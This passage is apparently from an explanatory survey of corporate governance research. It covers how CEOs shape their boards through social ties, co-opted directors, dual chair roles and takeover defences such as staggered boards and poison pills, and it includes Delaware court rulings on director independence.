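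At companies that lacked an independent majority in 2001, this share averaged 38%. The rules raised it by about nine percentage points relative to other companies, or roughly one extra appointee for every three companies. The new appointees also had more past ties to the CEO through employers, schools and clubs.

CEOs rarely needed to force anyone out to achieve this. Of 455 executives who dropped out of the top four at the affected companies between 2001 and 2004, 327 stayed with their company. The CEO had usually hired or promoted someone above them.

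CEOs also seem to have protected their own appointees on the board. The affected companies kept their boards at about nine members and made room for independent directors mainly by replacing gray outsiders. Of the top-four executives who lost a board seat, 84 had been appointed to their executive positions under an earlier CEO and only 19 under the current one. Age probably explains some of this difference, because the earlier appointees were closer to retirement.

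A CEO's allies in senior management can make dismissal less likely even when the board is independent. Directors depend on senior executives for information the CEO would rather not share, and often for a successor. Kim and Lu cite their own research with Khanna, which found that when a CEO had appointed more of the top executives, the company was more likely to commit fraud and the CEO was less likely to lose their job when the fraud came to light.

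The share of executives who were the CEO's appointees rose only at affected companies where social ties between the CEO and the independent directors did not increase. Kim and Lu suggest that a CEO with friends on the board has less need for allies among the executives. A study that measures only the board's formal independence would miss both kinds of support.

### How CEOs still influence nominations

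At most listed companies, the CEO can no longer sit on the nominating committee. But the CEO can still suggest candidates, meet them, and vote on the committee's recommendations as a member of the full board.

*Searching for Directors* (2025) examines 5,330 new independent directors whose companies disclosed who had recommended them. Search firms recommended 44% of these directors, other independent directors 30%, and the CEO 15%. Some directors had more than one recommender. Powerful CEOs recommended a larger share of their companies' new directors, and these directors then took a more management-friendly stance.

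The true share may be higher than 15%. *Searching for Directors* finds that many companies do not make this required disclosure, and those whose CEOs play a large role may be the most reluctant to reveal it. A CEO can also pass a name to a search firm or to a friendly director, who then appears as the source.

Directors who join during a CEO's tenure may feel some loyalty to that CEO, even if the CEO didn't recommend them. Kim and Lu point out that this applies to the independent directors companies appointed to satisfy the 2003 rules.

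### Similar backgrounds and friends of friends

Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, tested whether social ties weaken directors who are independent on paper. They studied the Fortune 100 from 1996 to 2005. They counted a director as socially tied to the CEO if at least two of the following applied:

- both had served in the military
- both had attended the same university and were born within three years of each other
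- both were born in the same US region or the same foreign country
- both had studied the same academic subject
- both had their main job in the same industry
- both had a tie to the same third director

By the usual definition, 87% of boards had an independent majority. When Hwang and Kim also excluded directors with social ties to the CEO, only 62% did. In 2000, for example, ten of the 13 directors at the healthcare company Cardinal Health were independent by the usual definition, but five of those ten had social ties to the CEO. One came from the CEO's home town, had attended the same university and had given the CEO's son a job.

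CEOs earned $3.3 million a year less, on average, when most directors had neither conventional nor social ties to them (average pay in the sample was $12.8 million). These boards also linked both pay and dismissal more closely to performance.

Hwang and Kim's definition of a tie measures similarity more than friendship. A CEO and a director who were both born in the Midwest and studied business count as tied even if they first met in the boardroom. Mistakes like this would normally make a real effect look smaller, so they are unlikely to explain the result. A more serious possibility is that complex companies both pay more and recruit directors who resemble the CEO. Hwang and Kim reply that the extra pay went with worse performance later, which would be odd if the pay rewarded a harder job.

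Evidence on pay is less consistent than evidence on dismissal. *Network connections, CEO compensation and involuntary turnover* (2017) found that CEOs earned more if they were linked to independent directors through a mutual contact, but not if they had a direct connection. Balsam, Kwack and Lee suggest that directors with visible ties to the CEO fear provoking outrage over pay. CEOs with either kind of connection were less likely to be forced out.

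### Ties through work, school and clubs

Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, defined ties in a way that makes it more likely that the director and CEO had actual contact. A director has a tie to the CEO if the two currently serve together at another company, previously worked for the same other company, attended the same school at the same time, or are active in the same charity, club or similar organisation. The data cover 2,083 S&P 1500 companies and 20,189 directors from 2000 to 2007.

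On average, about 15% of a company's directors had such a tie. At Citigroup in 2001, 56% of directors had such a tie to the CEO, Sandy Weill. Several of these ties came from past jobs at Travelers, the insurer that had merged with Citicorp to form the bank.

Fracassi and Tate found that companies with more powerful CEOs appointed directors with more ties to the CEO. They measured power mainly by counting provisions that protect managers from shareholders. When this count was one standard deviation higher, new directors had 18% more ties to the CEO. The pattern also appeared when they counted only ties through charities, clubs and similar activities, which makes it less likely that CEOs were simply recruiting people whose professional ability they had seen. But CEO power and the other factors in the analysis explained no more than 4% of the variation in new directors' ties.

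To test whether directors' ties to the CEO reduce a company's value, Fracassi and Tate looked at what happened after independent directors died or reached the company's mandatory retirement age. Of these 967 departures, 151 removed a tie to the CEO. Comparing companies with many and few ties would not have answered the question, because struggling companies may choose different directors.

They measured value by Tobin's Q, the market value of a company's assets divided by their value in its accounts. From the year before the departure to two years after it, this ratio rose by about 10% when the director had a tie to the CEO and by about 1% otherwise. The rise after losing a connected director was about 15% at companies with weak shareholder rights and 3% at those with strong rights, the latter too small to distinguish from chance.

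This is the best evidence in these studies that ties harm shareholders, but it is not conclusive. A gap as large as the one between connected and unconnected directors would arise by chance about 5.5% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. Only 17 of the 151 connected directors died in office, and the rest retired, which investors could have expected. The companies' value had also started to rise before the departures, although Fracassi and Tate point out that an ill director may stop being active well before leaving the board.

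Companies with more connected directors also made more acquisitions. Their bids reduced the value of their own shares by $473 million on average, $354 million more than other companies' bids did. This suggests that connected directors were less willing to stop a bad deal.

The 2003 rules do not appear to have reduced such ties. Fracassi and Tate found no significant change in the share of connected directors or in how often companies appointed them even as boards became more independent by the official definition.

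### Elite networks in France

The most direct evidence on dismissal comes from France, where a few selective colleges, the *grandes écoles*, educate much of the business elite. Graduates of two of them, Polytechnique and ENA, often move from senior government posts to management jobs at large companies, according to The Conversation's *France's elite schools and their alumni networks*.

In Nguyen's *Does the Rolodex Matter?* (2012), a CEO is connected if he or she shares social networks with several directors. Nguyen traced these networks through a directory of French executives that lists where each person studied and worked. The sample contains 2,536 half-yearly observations of the largest listed French companies between 1994 and 2001.

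*It's not what you know, it's who you know* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2012) reports that connected CEOs were almost three times less likely to be fired than unconnected CEOs after equally poor performance. If an unconnected CEO had a 12% chance of dismissal, for example, a connected one would have a chance of just over 4%. The result held when Nguyen allowed for differences in CEOs' ability and for the better information that connected directors may have.

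Connected CEOs were less likely to be fired, and those who were fired also fared better afterward. Only 62% of ousted CEOs found new employment, but those with connections were more likely to find a job, and to find a better one. Dismissal is therefore a weaker threat to connected CEOs.

The size of the effect may not carry over to the US, which has a larger and less concentrated business elite, but its direction matches the US findings of Hwang and Kim and of Balsam and colleagues. Connections beyond the CEO's own board may work differently. Liu (2010) found that ties to the company's directors protected US CEOs from losing their jobs, while CEOs with wide networks elsewhere left more often. One likely reason is that well-connected CEOs have more opportunities to move.

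### The case for connected directors

A director who knows the CEO well may be more useful to the company than a stranger. Nguyen accepts that personal connections can help a board get information the CEO would otherwise withhold, and can improve directors' advice. This resembles the theory of friendly boards, in which a CEO tells more to directors who are less likely to interfere. Recruiting through the CEO's contacts may also be cheaper, and the CEO may know which candidates are good.

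Connected directors' better information could even justify some of their leniency towards the CEO. Suppose a company loses money because a supplier fails, and a director who has known the CEO for 20 years can tell that the CEO handled the crisis well. A board of strangers might see only the loss and dismiss a good CEO. If boards usually kept connected CEOs for this reason, those CEOs' companies should do at least as well as others, but Nguyen found that companies with closely connected boards were more likely to underperform.

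Lee (2012), in *Social Networks, Risk Taking, and Firm Value*, found that US companies with ties between the CEO and directors made fewer acquisitions from 2000 to 2010, whereas Fracassi and Tate found that such companies made more. The samples overlap, so the conflict may come from differences in how the studies measure ties or analyse the data.

Whether closeness helps probably depends on how easily outsiders can understand the company. Kim and Lu describe a study by Duchin and coauthors, which found that requiring more independent directors reduced shareholder value where information was hard for outsiders to get and raised it where information was easy to get. Kim and Lu found a similar pattern for executives. When the rules led a CEO to appoint more of the senior team, the company's performance improved if outsiders found the company hard to understand, but not if they found it easy.

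A young biotechnology company might therefore benefit from directors the CEO trusts. A supermarket chain would have less reason to want them, because its sales and margins are easy to compare with competitors'. Even at the biotechnology company, the directors who best understand the CEO's work may be the least willing to fire the CEO.

### Friendship in the Delaware courts

Delaware judges can look beyond the exchanges' definition of independence. The issue often arises when a shareholder wants to sue a CEO or director on the company's behalf. The board normally controls such claims, so the shareholder must show that at least half of the directors could not consider the claim impartially.

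In a 2003 case about the software company Oracle, shareholders accused the CEO, Larry Ellison, and other directors of selling shares on inside information. Oracle gave the investigation to two new directors, both professors at Stanford University. One of the accused directors was also a Stanford professor and had taught one of the investigators. Another was a major donor to the university, and Ellison had given money and discussed giving more. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's main business court, ruled that the two professors had not proved their independence, even though neither relied on the accused for a living. (The accused directors later won the case.)

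In 2004 the state's Supreme Court set a stricter test for when friendship compromises a director's independence, in a case about Martha Stewart's media company. A shareholder argued that some directors could not judge Stewart impartially because they moved in the same social circles, went to the same events and described themselves as friends. The court held that this was not enough, and that the friendship had to be so close that a director would risk his or her reputation to protect it.

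The two rulings differ partly because Oracle's investigators had to prove their own independence, whereas in the Stewart case the shareholder had to prove that the directors lacked independence.

Courts later accepted stronger evidence of personal ties. In 2015, the Supreme Court doubted the independence of a director who had been a close friend of the company's chairman for 50 years and whose main job was at a firm the chairman could influence. In 2016, it also doubted the independence of a director of the games company Zynga who, with her husband, co-owned a private plane with the controlling shareholder. In its 2024 ruling on Elon Musk's pay, the Court of Chancery also considered his personal ties to Tesla's directors.

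In a 2019 case about the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, the Delaware Supreme Court doubted that one director could decide impartially whether to sue the CEO. The director owed his career to the CEO's family, which had also helped to raise money for a college that named a building after him. He had once voted against letting the CEO remain chairman, but the court considered suing someone a more serious step than disagreeing in a vote. Firing a CEO falls somewhere between the two, so a director's willingness to oppose the CEO on smaller matters is weak evidence that the director would fire the CEO.

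These cases concern lawsuits and transactions with conflicts of interest. They put little direct pressure on directors who keep an underperforming CEO because they are friends, since courts normally treat that decision as a business judgement and defer to it.

In March 2025, Delaware changed its company law to give more weight to the exchanges' definition of an independent director, which judges had treated as useful but not decisive. Now, if the board of a listed company finds that a director meets the exchange's criteria, a court must presume that the director is disinterested in any transaction to which he or she is not a party. A shareholder can overcome this presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" showing that the director has a material interest in the transaction or a material relationship with someone who does. Showing that an interested person nominated the director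 is not enough by itself.

A friendship can still meet this standard if it would reasonably be expected to impair the director's judgement. But shareholders now need more detailed evidence of it, and the same law narrowed the range of company records they can demand to see.

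## Whether board independence falls as a CEO stays longer

Hermalin and Weisbach's model implies that successful CEOs bargain for friendlier directors, so a board should become less independent the longer its CEO stays. In long historical records, independence falls with tenure, but very slowly. Another measure, the share of directors who joined after the CEO took office, rises quickly even when the number of independent directors stays the same. Researchers disagree about which measure better describes a board's willingness to dismiss its CEO.

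### Nine decades of board records

*CEO-board dynamics* (Graham, Kim and Leary, 2020) follows US listed companies from 1920 to 2011. The detailed figures here come from a 2019 draft of the paper, whose data start in 1918. The published abstract reports the same main findings. The draft covers 87,734 firm-years (a firm-year is one company in one year) and more than 10,000 CEO changes. For most of the period, the researchers copied the names of directors and officers by hand from printed investor manuals.

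They class a director as independent if he or she has never been an officer of the company and does not share the CEO's surname. The manuals do not record business ties, so a company's outside lawyer or banker counts as independent.

With data from many years, researchers can compare each company with itself over time. Suppose one company always has a board that is 50% independent and keeps its CEOs for 20 years, while another always has a board that is 80% independent and replaces its CEOs after five. Data from a single year will usually show less independence at the company whose CEO has served longer, even though neither board's independence ever changes.

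This problem appears in data for 1996 to 2011, where a comparison across companies links each extra year of tenure to 0.32 percentage points less independence. When Graham and colleagues compare each company only with itself, the figure drops to 0.02 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Over the full period, the same method gives a decline of 0.14 points a year. *CEO Power and Board Dynamics* (2017), an earlier summary of the research from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, gave 0.15 points.

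Even a comparison within one company could mislead if one CEO served for decades with a weak board and the next served briefly with a strong one. Graham and colleagues therefore also measured how far each CEO was through his or her own tenure, and found a similar decline in board independence of 0.16 points a year.

### How small the decline is

One director is 10% of a ten-member board, so if the independent share falls by 0.14 percentage points a year, a CEO would have to stay about 70 years before one independent director was replaced by one who is not independent.

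The decline is also relative to other companies. Average board independence rose from about 50% in the 1930s to 75% in 2011, and the estimate adjusts for this trend. Without the adjustment, the decline is too small to distinguish from zero. A CEO who served through the 1980s and 1990s probably saw the board become more independent, but by slightly less than other boards did.

The changes in board independence partly fit the bargaining model. When a company promotes an insider to CEO, independence rises by about half a percentage point, equivalent to one company in 20 replacing a non-independent director with an independent one. Some of this rise may come from executives who leave the board after losing the contest to become CEO. When Graham and colleagues exclude these directors, the rise mostly disappears, but the later decline remains.

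After a CEO's first three years, board independence falls if the company was more profitable than average for its industry during those years, and otherwise stays roughly flat. Good results across a whole industry do not speed up the decline, which suggests that boards make concessions to CEOs they consider able rather than lucky. The effect is small, since a return on assets seven percentage points higher, a typical difference, speeds up the decline by only 0.2 points a year.

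A company's history matters much more to board independence than the CEO's tenure does. About 35% of directors change in the year a new CEO arrives, but companies mostly replace them with directors of the same kind. Of the companies in the least independent quarter, 59% were still in that quarter ten years later.

CEOs hired from outside do not fit the bargaining model. Independence falls by 2.8 points when an outsider arrives and recovers most of the loss over about six years. The model predicts a rise, because the board knows little about an outsider, who has no record at the company to bargain with. Graham and colleagues suggest that independence falls because a newcomer needs advice from directors who know the business. Part of the drop could also come from how directors are counted, since an independent director who takes over as CEO no longer counts as independent.

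### The chair as a substitute

A CEO can also gain influence over the board by becoming its chair. Graham and colleagues find that each extra year of tenure makes a CEO 2.2 percentage points more likely to chair the board. This effect is much larger than the effect on board independence and usually comes earlier in a CEO's tenure.

From 2002, when the stock exchanges proposed requiring a majority of independent directors, the yearly decline in board independence shrinks from 0.15 points to 0.05, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The chance that the CEO also chairs the board rises faster, by 2.7 points a year instead of 2.2. Graham and colleagues interpret this to mean that if the rules stop a successful CEO from getting friendlier directors, the CEO bargains for the chair instead.

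They find further support in earlier decades, but the fit is loose.

| Period | Independence, per year of tenure | Chance of being a dual chair, per year of tenure |
|---|---|---|
| 1918–1947 | −0.23 points | +1.3 points |
| 1948–1977 | −0.04 points | +2.3 points |
| 1978–2011 | −0.11 points | +2.7 points |

The first two periods are consistent with substitution. But both effects grew between the second and third periods. The decline in independence had also nearly disappeared before, in 1948–1977, without any such rule.

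After 2002, tenure predicted more strongly whether a CEO also chaired the board, but this may have happened without any bargaining. Companies were increasingly separating the two jobs in these years. If they usually did so when a new CEO arrived, long-serving CEOs would have kept the chair while new CEOs went without it.

CEOs who also chair the board seem to be safer in their jobs. In data from 1960 to 2011, the link between poor share returns and a CEO's departure was 46% weaker for them. This does not show that combining the jobs harms a company. Jayaraman et al. (2021), in *The influence of learning and bargaining on CEO–chair duality*, describe the evidence on how combining them affects performance as inconclusive.

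### Directors who joined after the CEO

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, argue that the usual measure of independence misses directors' loyalty to the CEO under whom they joined. They propose two measures:

- Co-option is the number of directors who joined after the CEO took office, divided by the size of the board.
- Non-co-opted independence is the number of independent directors who were already on the board when the CEO took office, divided by the size of the board.

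A hypothetical board has ten members, and its CEO has been in office for six years. Seven directors are independent, of whom three joined before the CEO took office and four joined afterwards. The other three are the CEO and a lawyer, who were both on the board before the CEO took office, and a finance chief, who joined afterwards. Five years later, two of the three earlier independent directors have retired, and two new independent directors have replaced them.

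| Measure | After 6 years | After 11 years |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 7/10 = 0.7 | 7/10 = 0.7 |
| Co-option | 5/10 = 0.5 | 7/10 = 0.7 |
| Non-co-opted independence | 3/10 = 0.3 | 1/10 = 0.1 |

The usual measure of board independence has not changed, but only one of the current independent directors was appointed before this CEO took office.

The same pattern appears in data on S&P 1500 companies from 1996 to 2010, where board independence stays at around 69% throughout a CEO's tenure while co-option rises. Co-option averages 0.47.

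Coles and colleagues find that forced departures depend much less on performance when co-option is high. Raising co-option by one standard deviation, from 0.47 to 0.79, removes about two-thirds of the sensitivity of turnover to performance. Their estimates imply that if a company's share return falls a further 40 percentage points behind the market, the CEO's risk of being forced out rises by about 70% when co-option is average, about 20% when it is one standard deviation higher, and about 4% when every director joined after the CEO.

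The same increase in co-option is also associated with 7% higher CEO pay, or about $345,000 a year, and 3% higher capital spending. Independent directors who joined after the CEO show the same pattern as other co-opted directors. When more independent directors joined before the CEO, pay is lower and dismissal depends more on performance. Once the analysis includes co-option, board independence as ordinarily measured does little to explain dismissals.

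At average performance, forced departures are more common when co-option is higher, the opposite of what the idea that co-option protects CEOs would suggest. This may come from the method, which compares years within companies that had at least one forced departure. A departure comes at the end of a CEO's tenure, when co-option is usually highest.

### Using the 2002 rules to test for cause

Companies with highly co-opted boards may differ in other ways that protect their CEOs. Coles and colleagues used the exchanges' new rules to account for this. Companies without an independent majority generally complied by adding independent directors, all of whom were co-opted by definition. The rules therefore increased co-option as well as independence, for reasons unrelated to the CEO's record.

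Other reforms arrived at the same time, such as stricter committees and closer press scrutiny. Coles and colleagues removed their influence in three steps:

1. They estimated how strongly co-option affected each outcome, before and after the rules, at companies that already complied and at those that did not.
2. They took the change at companies that already complied as the effect of the other reforms.
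3. They subtracted that change from the later estimate for companies that had to add directors. What remains should be the effect of co-option itself.

The result for pay held up well. The estimated effect on dismissals was more than four times the original estimate, but too imprecise to rule out zero. The effect on investment was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

This test assumes that the rules caused the later differences in co-option at the affected companies. That assumption becomes less plausible with time, because whenever one of these companies changed its CEO, nearly all its directors stopped counting as co-opted, and co-option then built up again as usual.

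Guo and Masulis studied the same rules and found that affected boards linked dismissal more closely to performance. The two findings seem to conflict, because the rules raised both independence and co-option. Both could be true if the new directors were stricter than the ones they replaced but less strict than independent directors appointed before the CEO. The rules may also have had a delayed benefit, since a director who joins under one CEO is not co-opted by the next.

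### Loyalty or the passage of time

Graham and colleagues agree with Coles and colleagues that, after the mid-1990s, formal independence hardly changes during a CEO's tenure in either set of data. They disagree about what to measure. The bargaining model depends on directors' willingness to monitor, which is not the same as formal independence, so the tiny decline that Graham and colleagues found could hide a larger change in how directors behave.

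But co-option does not measure loyalty directly either, because it counts every director who joined after the CEO took office, whoever chose them. If an activist investor forces a company with a ten-person board to replace two directors who predate the CEO with two hostile ones, co-option rises by 0.2.

Co-option would rise even if CEOs had no influence over nominations. If a board replaced a random 10% of its directors every year without consulting the CEO, co-option after six years, the median tenure in the data, would be 1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47. Coles and colleagues found the same average, so the average level of co-option is no evidence that CEOs capture their boards.

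The link between co-option and dismissal is stronger evidence, but a CEO's tenure could explain much of it. Coles and colleagues tried to separate co-option from tenure by using only the part of co-option that tenure does not predict. The effect on dismissals was then only marginally significant, and it lost significance when they also let other features of the board affect the link between performance and dismissal. The result was more robust with a measure that gives more weight to co-opted directors who have served longer. Tenure, used in place of co-option, weakened the link between performance and dismissal in a similar way but did not predict higher pay or investment. The evidence that co-option matters separately from tenure is therefore stronger for pay than for dismissals.

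Coles and colleagues' definition of a forced departure adds to the difficulty. They class a departure as forced if the CEO is under 60 and as voluntary otherwise, without checking press reports. Co-option has usually risen by the time a CEO reaches 60, so it could appear to protect CEOs aged 60 or over whose boards had pushed them out. Jenter and Lewellen found the same distortion in studies of tenure. Under the age rule, a 50-year-old who leaves for a better job also counts as forced out.

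Graham and colleagues count every change of CEO, which avoids the age rule. They still find that departures respond about 40% less to share returns once a CEO has served more than nine years, although the difference is only marginally significant. So the age rule probably does not explain all the protection that comes with tenure.

Other research indirectly supports the importance of directors who predate the CEO. Li and Wahid, in *Director Tenure Diversity and Board Monitoring Effectiveness*, found that CEO turnover depended more on performance when directors' lengths of service varied more. Such boards are more likely to include both newcomers and directors who served under an earlier CEO. Later studies have also linked co-option to lower dividends and fewer clawback policies, which let a company recover pay from its executives.

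Co-option may also have benefits. Coles and colleagues report preliminary evidence that it is associated with higher company value where CEOs need to invest heavily in company-specific knowledge. A CEO who feels secure may be more willing to make that investment.

### Whether long-serving CEOs deserve their protection

A board may stop reacting to bad results because it has become loyal to the CEO or because it has good reason to trust the CEO. Dikolli, Mayew and Nanda (2014), in *CEO tenure and the performance-turnover relation*, tried to distinguish these explanations. In a broad sample of US companies, they found that the chance of a performance-related dismissal falls with tenure. They then followed CEOs who took office during the study period.

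CEOs who survived had better results, and this held equally across the governance arrangements companies had chosen. Monitoring declined as a CEO's tenure lengthened and increased after a new CEO arrived. Dikolli and colleagues attribute this mainly to learning about the CEO's ability, as in the bargaining model.

If weak governance were the main cause, the pattern should have differed between well and poorly governed companies. But this test works only if the researchers' governance measures capture how willing directors are to act. The learning explanation is also hard to reconcile with Jenter and Lewellen's finding that boards' responsiveness to new results stays about the same during a CEO's first ten years.

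Share prices after a CEO's death offer another test. If long-serving CEOs keep their jobs because they are unusually able, the share price should fall when one dies. Graham and colleagues examined 336 cases between 1950 and 2011 in which a CEO died or left because of serious illness. They measured returns relative to the market over the five trading days centered on the announcement.

Shares reacted about three percentage points better when the CEO was powerful, which they defined in three ways.

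| Type of CEO | Extra return, all cases | Total return, all cases | Extra return, sudden deaths | Total return, sudden deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 11 years in office | +2.7 points | +3.3% | +3.1 points | +1.8% |
| Dual chair | +3.1 points | +1.8% | +2.0 points | −0.1% |
| Founder | +3.1 points | +3.0% | +3.5 points | +1.7% |

The extra return is the difference between each group's return and that of all other CEOs in the sample. For sudden deaths, part of this difference comes from the 1.3% to 2.1% fall in shares when a less powerful CEO died, so shareholders gained less than 3% when a powerful one died. For dual chairs, the extra return after a sudden death is too small to distinguish from chance.

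Graham and colleagues see the reaction as a sign that powerful CEOs become entrenched, but accept that it could fit other theories. For example, a company may have promised its CEO generous pay and security in later years as a reward for earlier effort. When the CEO dies, shareholders no longer bear the cost of that promise, even if it was a good decision at the time. Long-serving CEOs are also likely to be older, and the comparison does not separate the effect of age from that of power.

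## Staggered boards, poison pills and entrenchment indices

Outsiders who want a new CEO can try to replace a board that refuses to act. A challenger can run rival candidates for the board, which is called a proxy fight. A bidder can make a tender offer, an offer to buy shares directly from their owners, and use the votes to elect new directors. Many companies have legal defences that slow these challenges, and a defence that keeps directors in their seats also protects the CEO they support.

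### A hostile bid against a staggered board

A poison pill is a threat to issue new shares to every shareholder except a hostile bidder, which would dilute the bidder's stake and make the takeover too expensive (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Poison Pills in the Shadow of the Law*, 2023). The trigger is usually a stake of 10% to 15% (Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell, *What Matters in Corporate Governance?*, 2009).

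Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $40 each, and a bidder ignores the pill and buys 20 million of them. Every other shareholder may now buy one new share at $20 for each share they own. If they all do, the company has 180 million shares and an extra $1.6 billion in cash, and each share is worth about $31. The bidder's stake falls from 20% to 11% and loses about $178 million in value, which the other shareholders gain.

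A sensible bidder therefore stops below the trigger and tries to elect directors who will cancel the pill. A staggered board makes this slow, because it divides the directors into groups, almost always three, and only one group stands for election each year. A bid for a company with nine directors and a yearly meeting in May might go as follows:

1. In January, the bidder offers $50 a share. The directors reject the offer and adopt a pill, which they can do without a shareholder vote.
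2. In May, three seats come up for election and the bidder's candidates win them all. The old directors still hold six of the nine seats, so they keep both the pill and the CEO.
3. In May of the next year, three more seats come up and the bidder wins again. Its candidates now hold six seats and can cancel the pill, accept the offer and dismiss the CEO.

The bidder needs five of the nine seats but can win only three at a time, so control takes two elections and 16 months. If all the directors stood every year, it would take one election and four months. A bid made in June, just after a meeting, would take 23 months instead of 11. The bidder has to keep its financing in place throughout and persuade shareholders twice. Shareholders usually cannot speed this up by removing directors between elections, since removal generally requires cause.

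### Voting rules, dual-class shares and golden parachutes

The bidder might try to gain control sooner by changing the bylaws, the company's internal rules. If shareholders could enlarge the board from nine seats to 19 and fill the ten new ones, the bidder could take control at the first meeting. Some companies prevent this by requiring a supermajority, or more than a simple majority of votes, to change the bylaws. A Delaware court found that a requirement of two-thirds of all shares made it practically impossible for outside shareholders to remove defences that managers had put in the bylaws. For example, if 90% of shares are voted and managers own 15%, the bidder needs 89% of the votes that managers don't hold.

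Other supermajority rules apply to mergers and to changes in the charter, the company's founding document. They can let managers who own a large block of shares obstruct a takeover even after losing control of the board.

Dual-class shares can make all these defences unnecessary. If a founder owns 10% of a company's shares and each carries ten votes, while every other share carries one, the founder has 53% of the votes. No bid or proxy fight can then succeed without the founder's consent.

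A golden parachute promises executives a large payment if they lose their jobs after a change of control, but it does not block a takeover. Suppose a CEO would lose a job worth $10 million to them in a takeover but gain $2 million on their shares. The CEO has good reason to resist, but a $9 million parachute would leave them $1 million better off if the bid succeeds. Shareholders may gain from this, but the payment also gives the CEO less reason to fear the poor results that attract bidders.

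### Two ways to count defences

Companies adopted most of these defences in the 1980s, when high-risk "junk" bonds made it possible to finance hostile bids for even the largest companies. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2003), in *Corporate Governance and Equity Prices*, studied how companies with many defences performed in the following decade. They followed about 1,500 large US companies and scored each one on 24 provisions, which included state takeover laws as well as companies' own rules. A company got a point for each provision that weakened its shareholders' rights. Secret ballots and cumulative voting, which lets shareholders concentrate their votes on one candidate, strengthen those rights, so a company got a point for each of these two it lacked.

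Scores ranged from 2 to 18 and averaged about 9. Gompers and colleagues called companies scoring 5 or lower "democracies" and those scoring 14 or higher "dictatorships". In 1990, IBM and Walmart were democracies, while Kmart and Time Warner were dictatorships.

A dollar invested in the democracies in September 1990 grew to $7.07 by the end of 1999, compared with $3.39 for the dictatorships. After adjusting for market movements, company size, valuation and recent price trends, the democracies still earned 8.5 percentage points more a year. Companies with more defences also had a lower Tobin's Q, the ratio of market to accounting value. Each extra point lowered the ratio by 2.2 percentage points in 1990 and 11.4 points in 1999.

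Bebchuk and colleagues suspected that only a few of the 24 provisions mattered. They picked out those that shareholders had regularly voted against in 2003 and 2004, and checked the list with six leading takeover lawyers. Their "entrenchment index" gives one point for each of these:

- a staggered board
- limits on shareholders' power to amend the bylaws
- a supermajority requirement for mergers
- a supermajority requirement for charter amendments
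- a poison pill
- golden parachutes

Each additional point on the six-provision entrenchment index was associated with a company value about 4% lower, while the other 18 provisions together had no negative association with value. From 1990 to 2003, shares in companies with none of the six provisions returned about 7 percentage points a year more than shares in companies with five or six, after adjusting for other factors.

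The selection method slightly weakens this result. Shareholders cast those votes at the end of the period, when they already knew which companies had done badly, so the index may partly reflect the performance it appears to explain.

### Whether defences cause poor performance

Companies do not adopt defences at random, and Gompers and colleagues considered three explanations for their results. Defences may let managers waste money without fear of removal. Managers may have foreseen poor performance and adopted defences to save their jobs. Or companies with many defences may have differed in some other way that happened to matter in the 1990s.

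They found some evidence that defences cause waste, since companies with more defences invested more and made more acquisitions. They found no evidence that managers had foreseen the decline. Industry differences explained between a sixth and a third of the gap in returns, and an unmeasured difference, such as company culture, could explain the rest.

Bebchuk and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that low value leads companies to adopt defences. A high score in 1990 predicted low value about a decade later, even after controlling for value in 1990. Companies that added provisions also lost value compared with their own past. Both results are consistent with defences reducing value, but a company whose prospects are getting worse might both lose value and add defences. Bebchuk and colleagues also point out that the two explanations are compatible, because defences adopted by weak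 companies may then prevent takeovers that would have improved them.

### The return gap disappears

Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang (2010), in *Learning and the Disappearing Association between Governance and Returns*, repeated both analyses for 2000 to 2008 and found no gap in returns that they could distinguish from zero. They argue that investors had learned to tell well-governed companies from poorly governed ones.

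Suppose a company's shares trade at $100, but weak governance makes them worth only $80. Investors who buy at $100 will earn poor returns until the price reaches $80. After that, new investors will earn normal returns even if the company is still just as badly run, because the price already reflects its problems.

If this is right, companies with few takeover defences should have kept surprising investors with good profits until about 2001 and then stopped, and that is what happened. Press coverage of corporate governance and proposals from institutional investors also rose sharply at about the time of the change. Companies with more defences continued to have lower values and weaker operating performance.

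The timing is not conclusive, because technology shares also collapsed in the early 2000s and there was a series of accounting scandals. The pattern persisted when Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang left out technology companies. But the learning theory explains only why returns changed, not whether defences caused the lower values.

### Errors in the data

Both indices rely on summaries of company rules from one organisation, the Investor Responsibility Research Center. In *Cleaning Corporate Governance*, Frankenreiter, Hwang and colleagues (2021) collected the original charters of thousands of companies and estimated that the 24-provision index had an error rate of more than 80%. When they corrected the errors, the link between good governance and higher returns became much weaker.

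An index with 24 parts can easily have a high error rate. If each part were wrong 7% of the time and the errors were independent, 82% of companies would have at least one error. Many scores could therefore be wrong by only a point or so. But random errors usually make a real relationship look weaker, so correcting them should have strengthened the link. Because the link weakened instead, the errors may have helped to create it.

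### Pills that a board can adopt overnight

A board can adopt a poison pill at short notice, so even a company without one has a "shadow pill" it can use when a bid arrives. This makes it hard to see why companies that already have a pill should be worth less than those that don't.

In *The Insignificance of Clear-Day Poison Pills*, Catan (2016) studied pills that boards had adopted as a precaution, with no bidder in sight, using data on more than 2,100 companies from 1996 to 2014. Companies with such pills were worth less, but their value had fallen before they adopted the pill, mostly two to three quarters earlier. It did not fall significantly in the quarter of adoption and remained stable afterwards.

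Companies that gave up their poison pills did not gain value. This is useful evidence because the timing had little to do with how the companies were doing. In December 2004, ISS, which advises investors on how to vote, began recommending that they withhold votes from directors who adopted or renewed a precautionary pill. More than 90% of companies kept their pill until it was due to expire, and more than 70% of those then let it lapse.

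The lawyers whom Bebchuk and colleagues interviewed said that having a pill in place before a bid could still matter because it stops an investor from quickly buying a large stake, saves the board from adopting one during a takeover battle, and signals that the directors will resist. Catan's results suggest that these advantages have little effect on company value. But they cannot show whether pills in general are harmless, because every company he studied could adopt one. If this "shadow pill" protects all boards equally, comparing companies with and without a pill will miss its effect.

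In *Poison Pills in the Shadow of the Law*, Cremers, Litov and Sepe tested the effect of the shadow pill using laws that strengthened boards' right to adopt a poison pill. They compared companies whose boards had the stronger right with companies whose boards did not yet have it, which was possible because states passed the laws at different times. The laws increased company value, especially at innovative companies with more intangible assets, such as patents.

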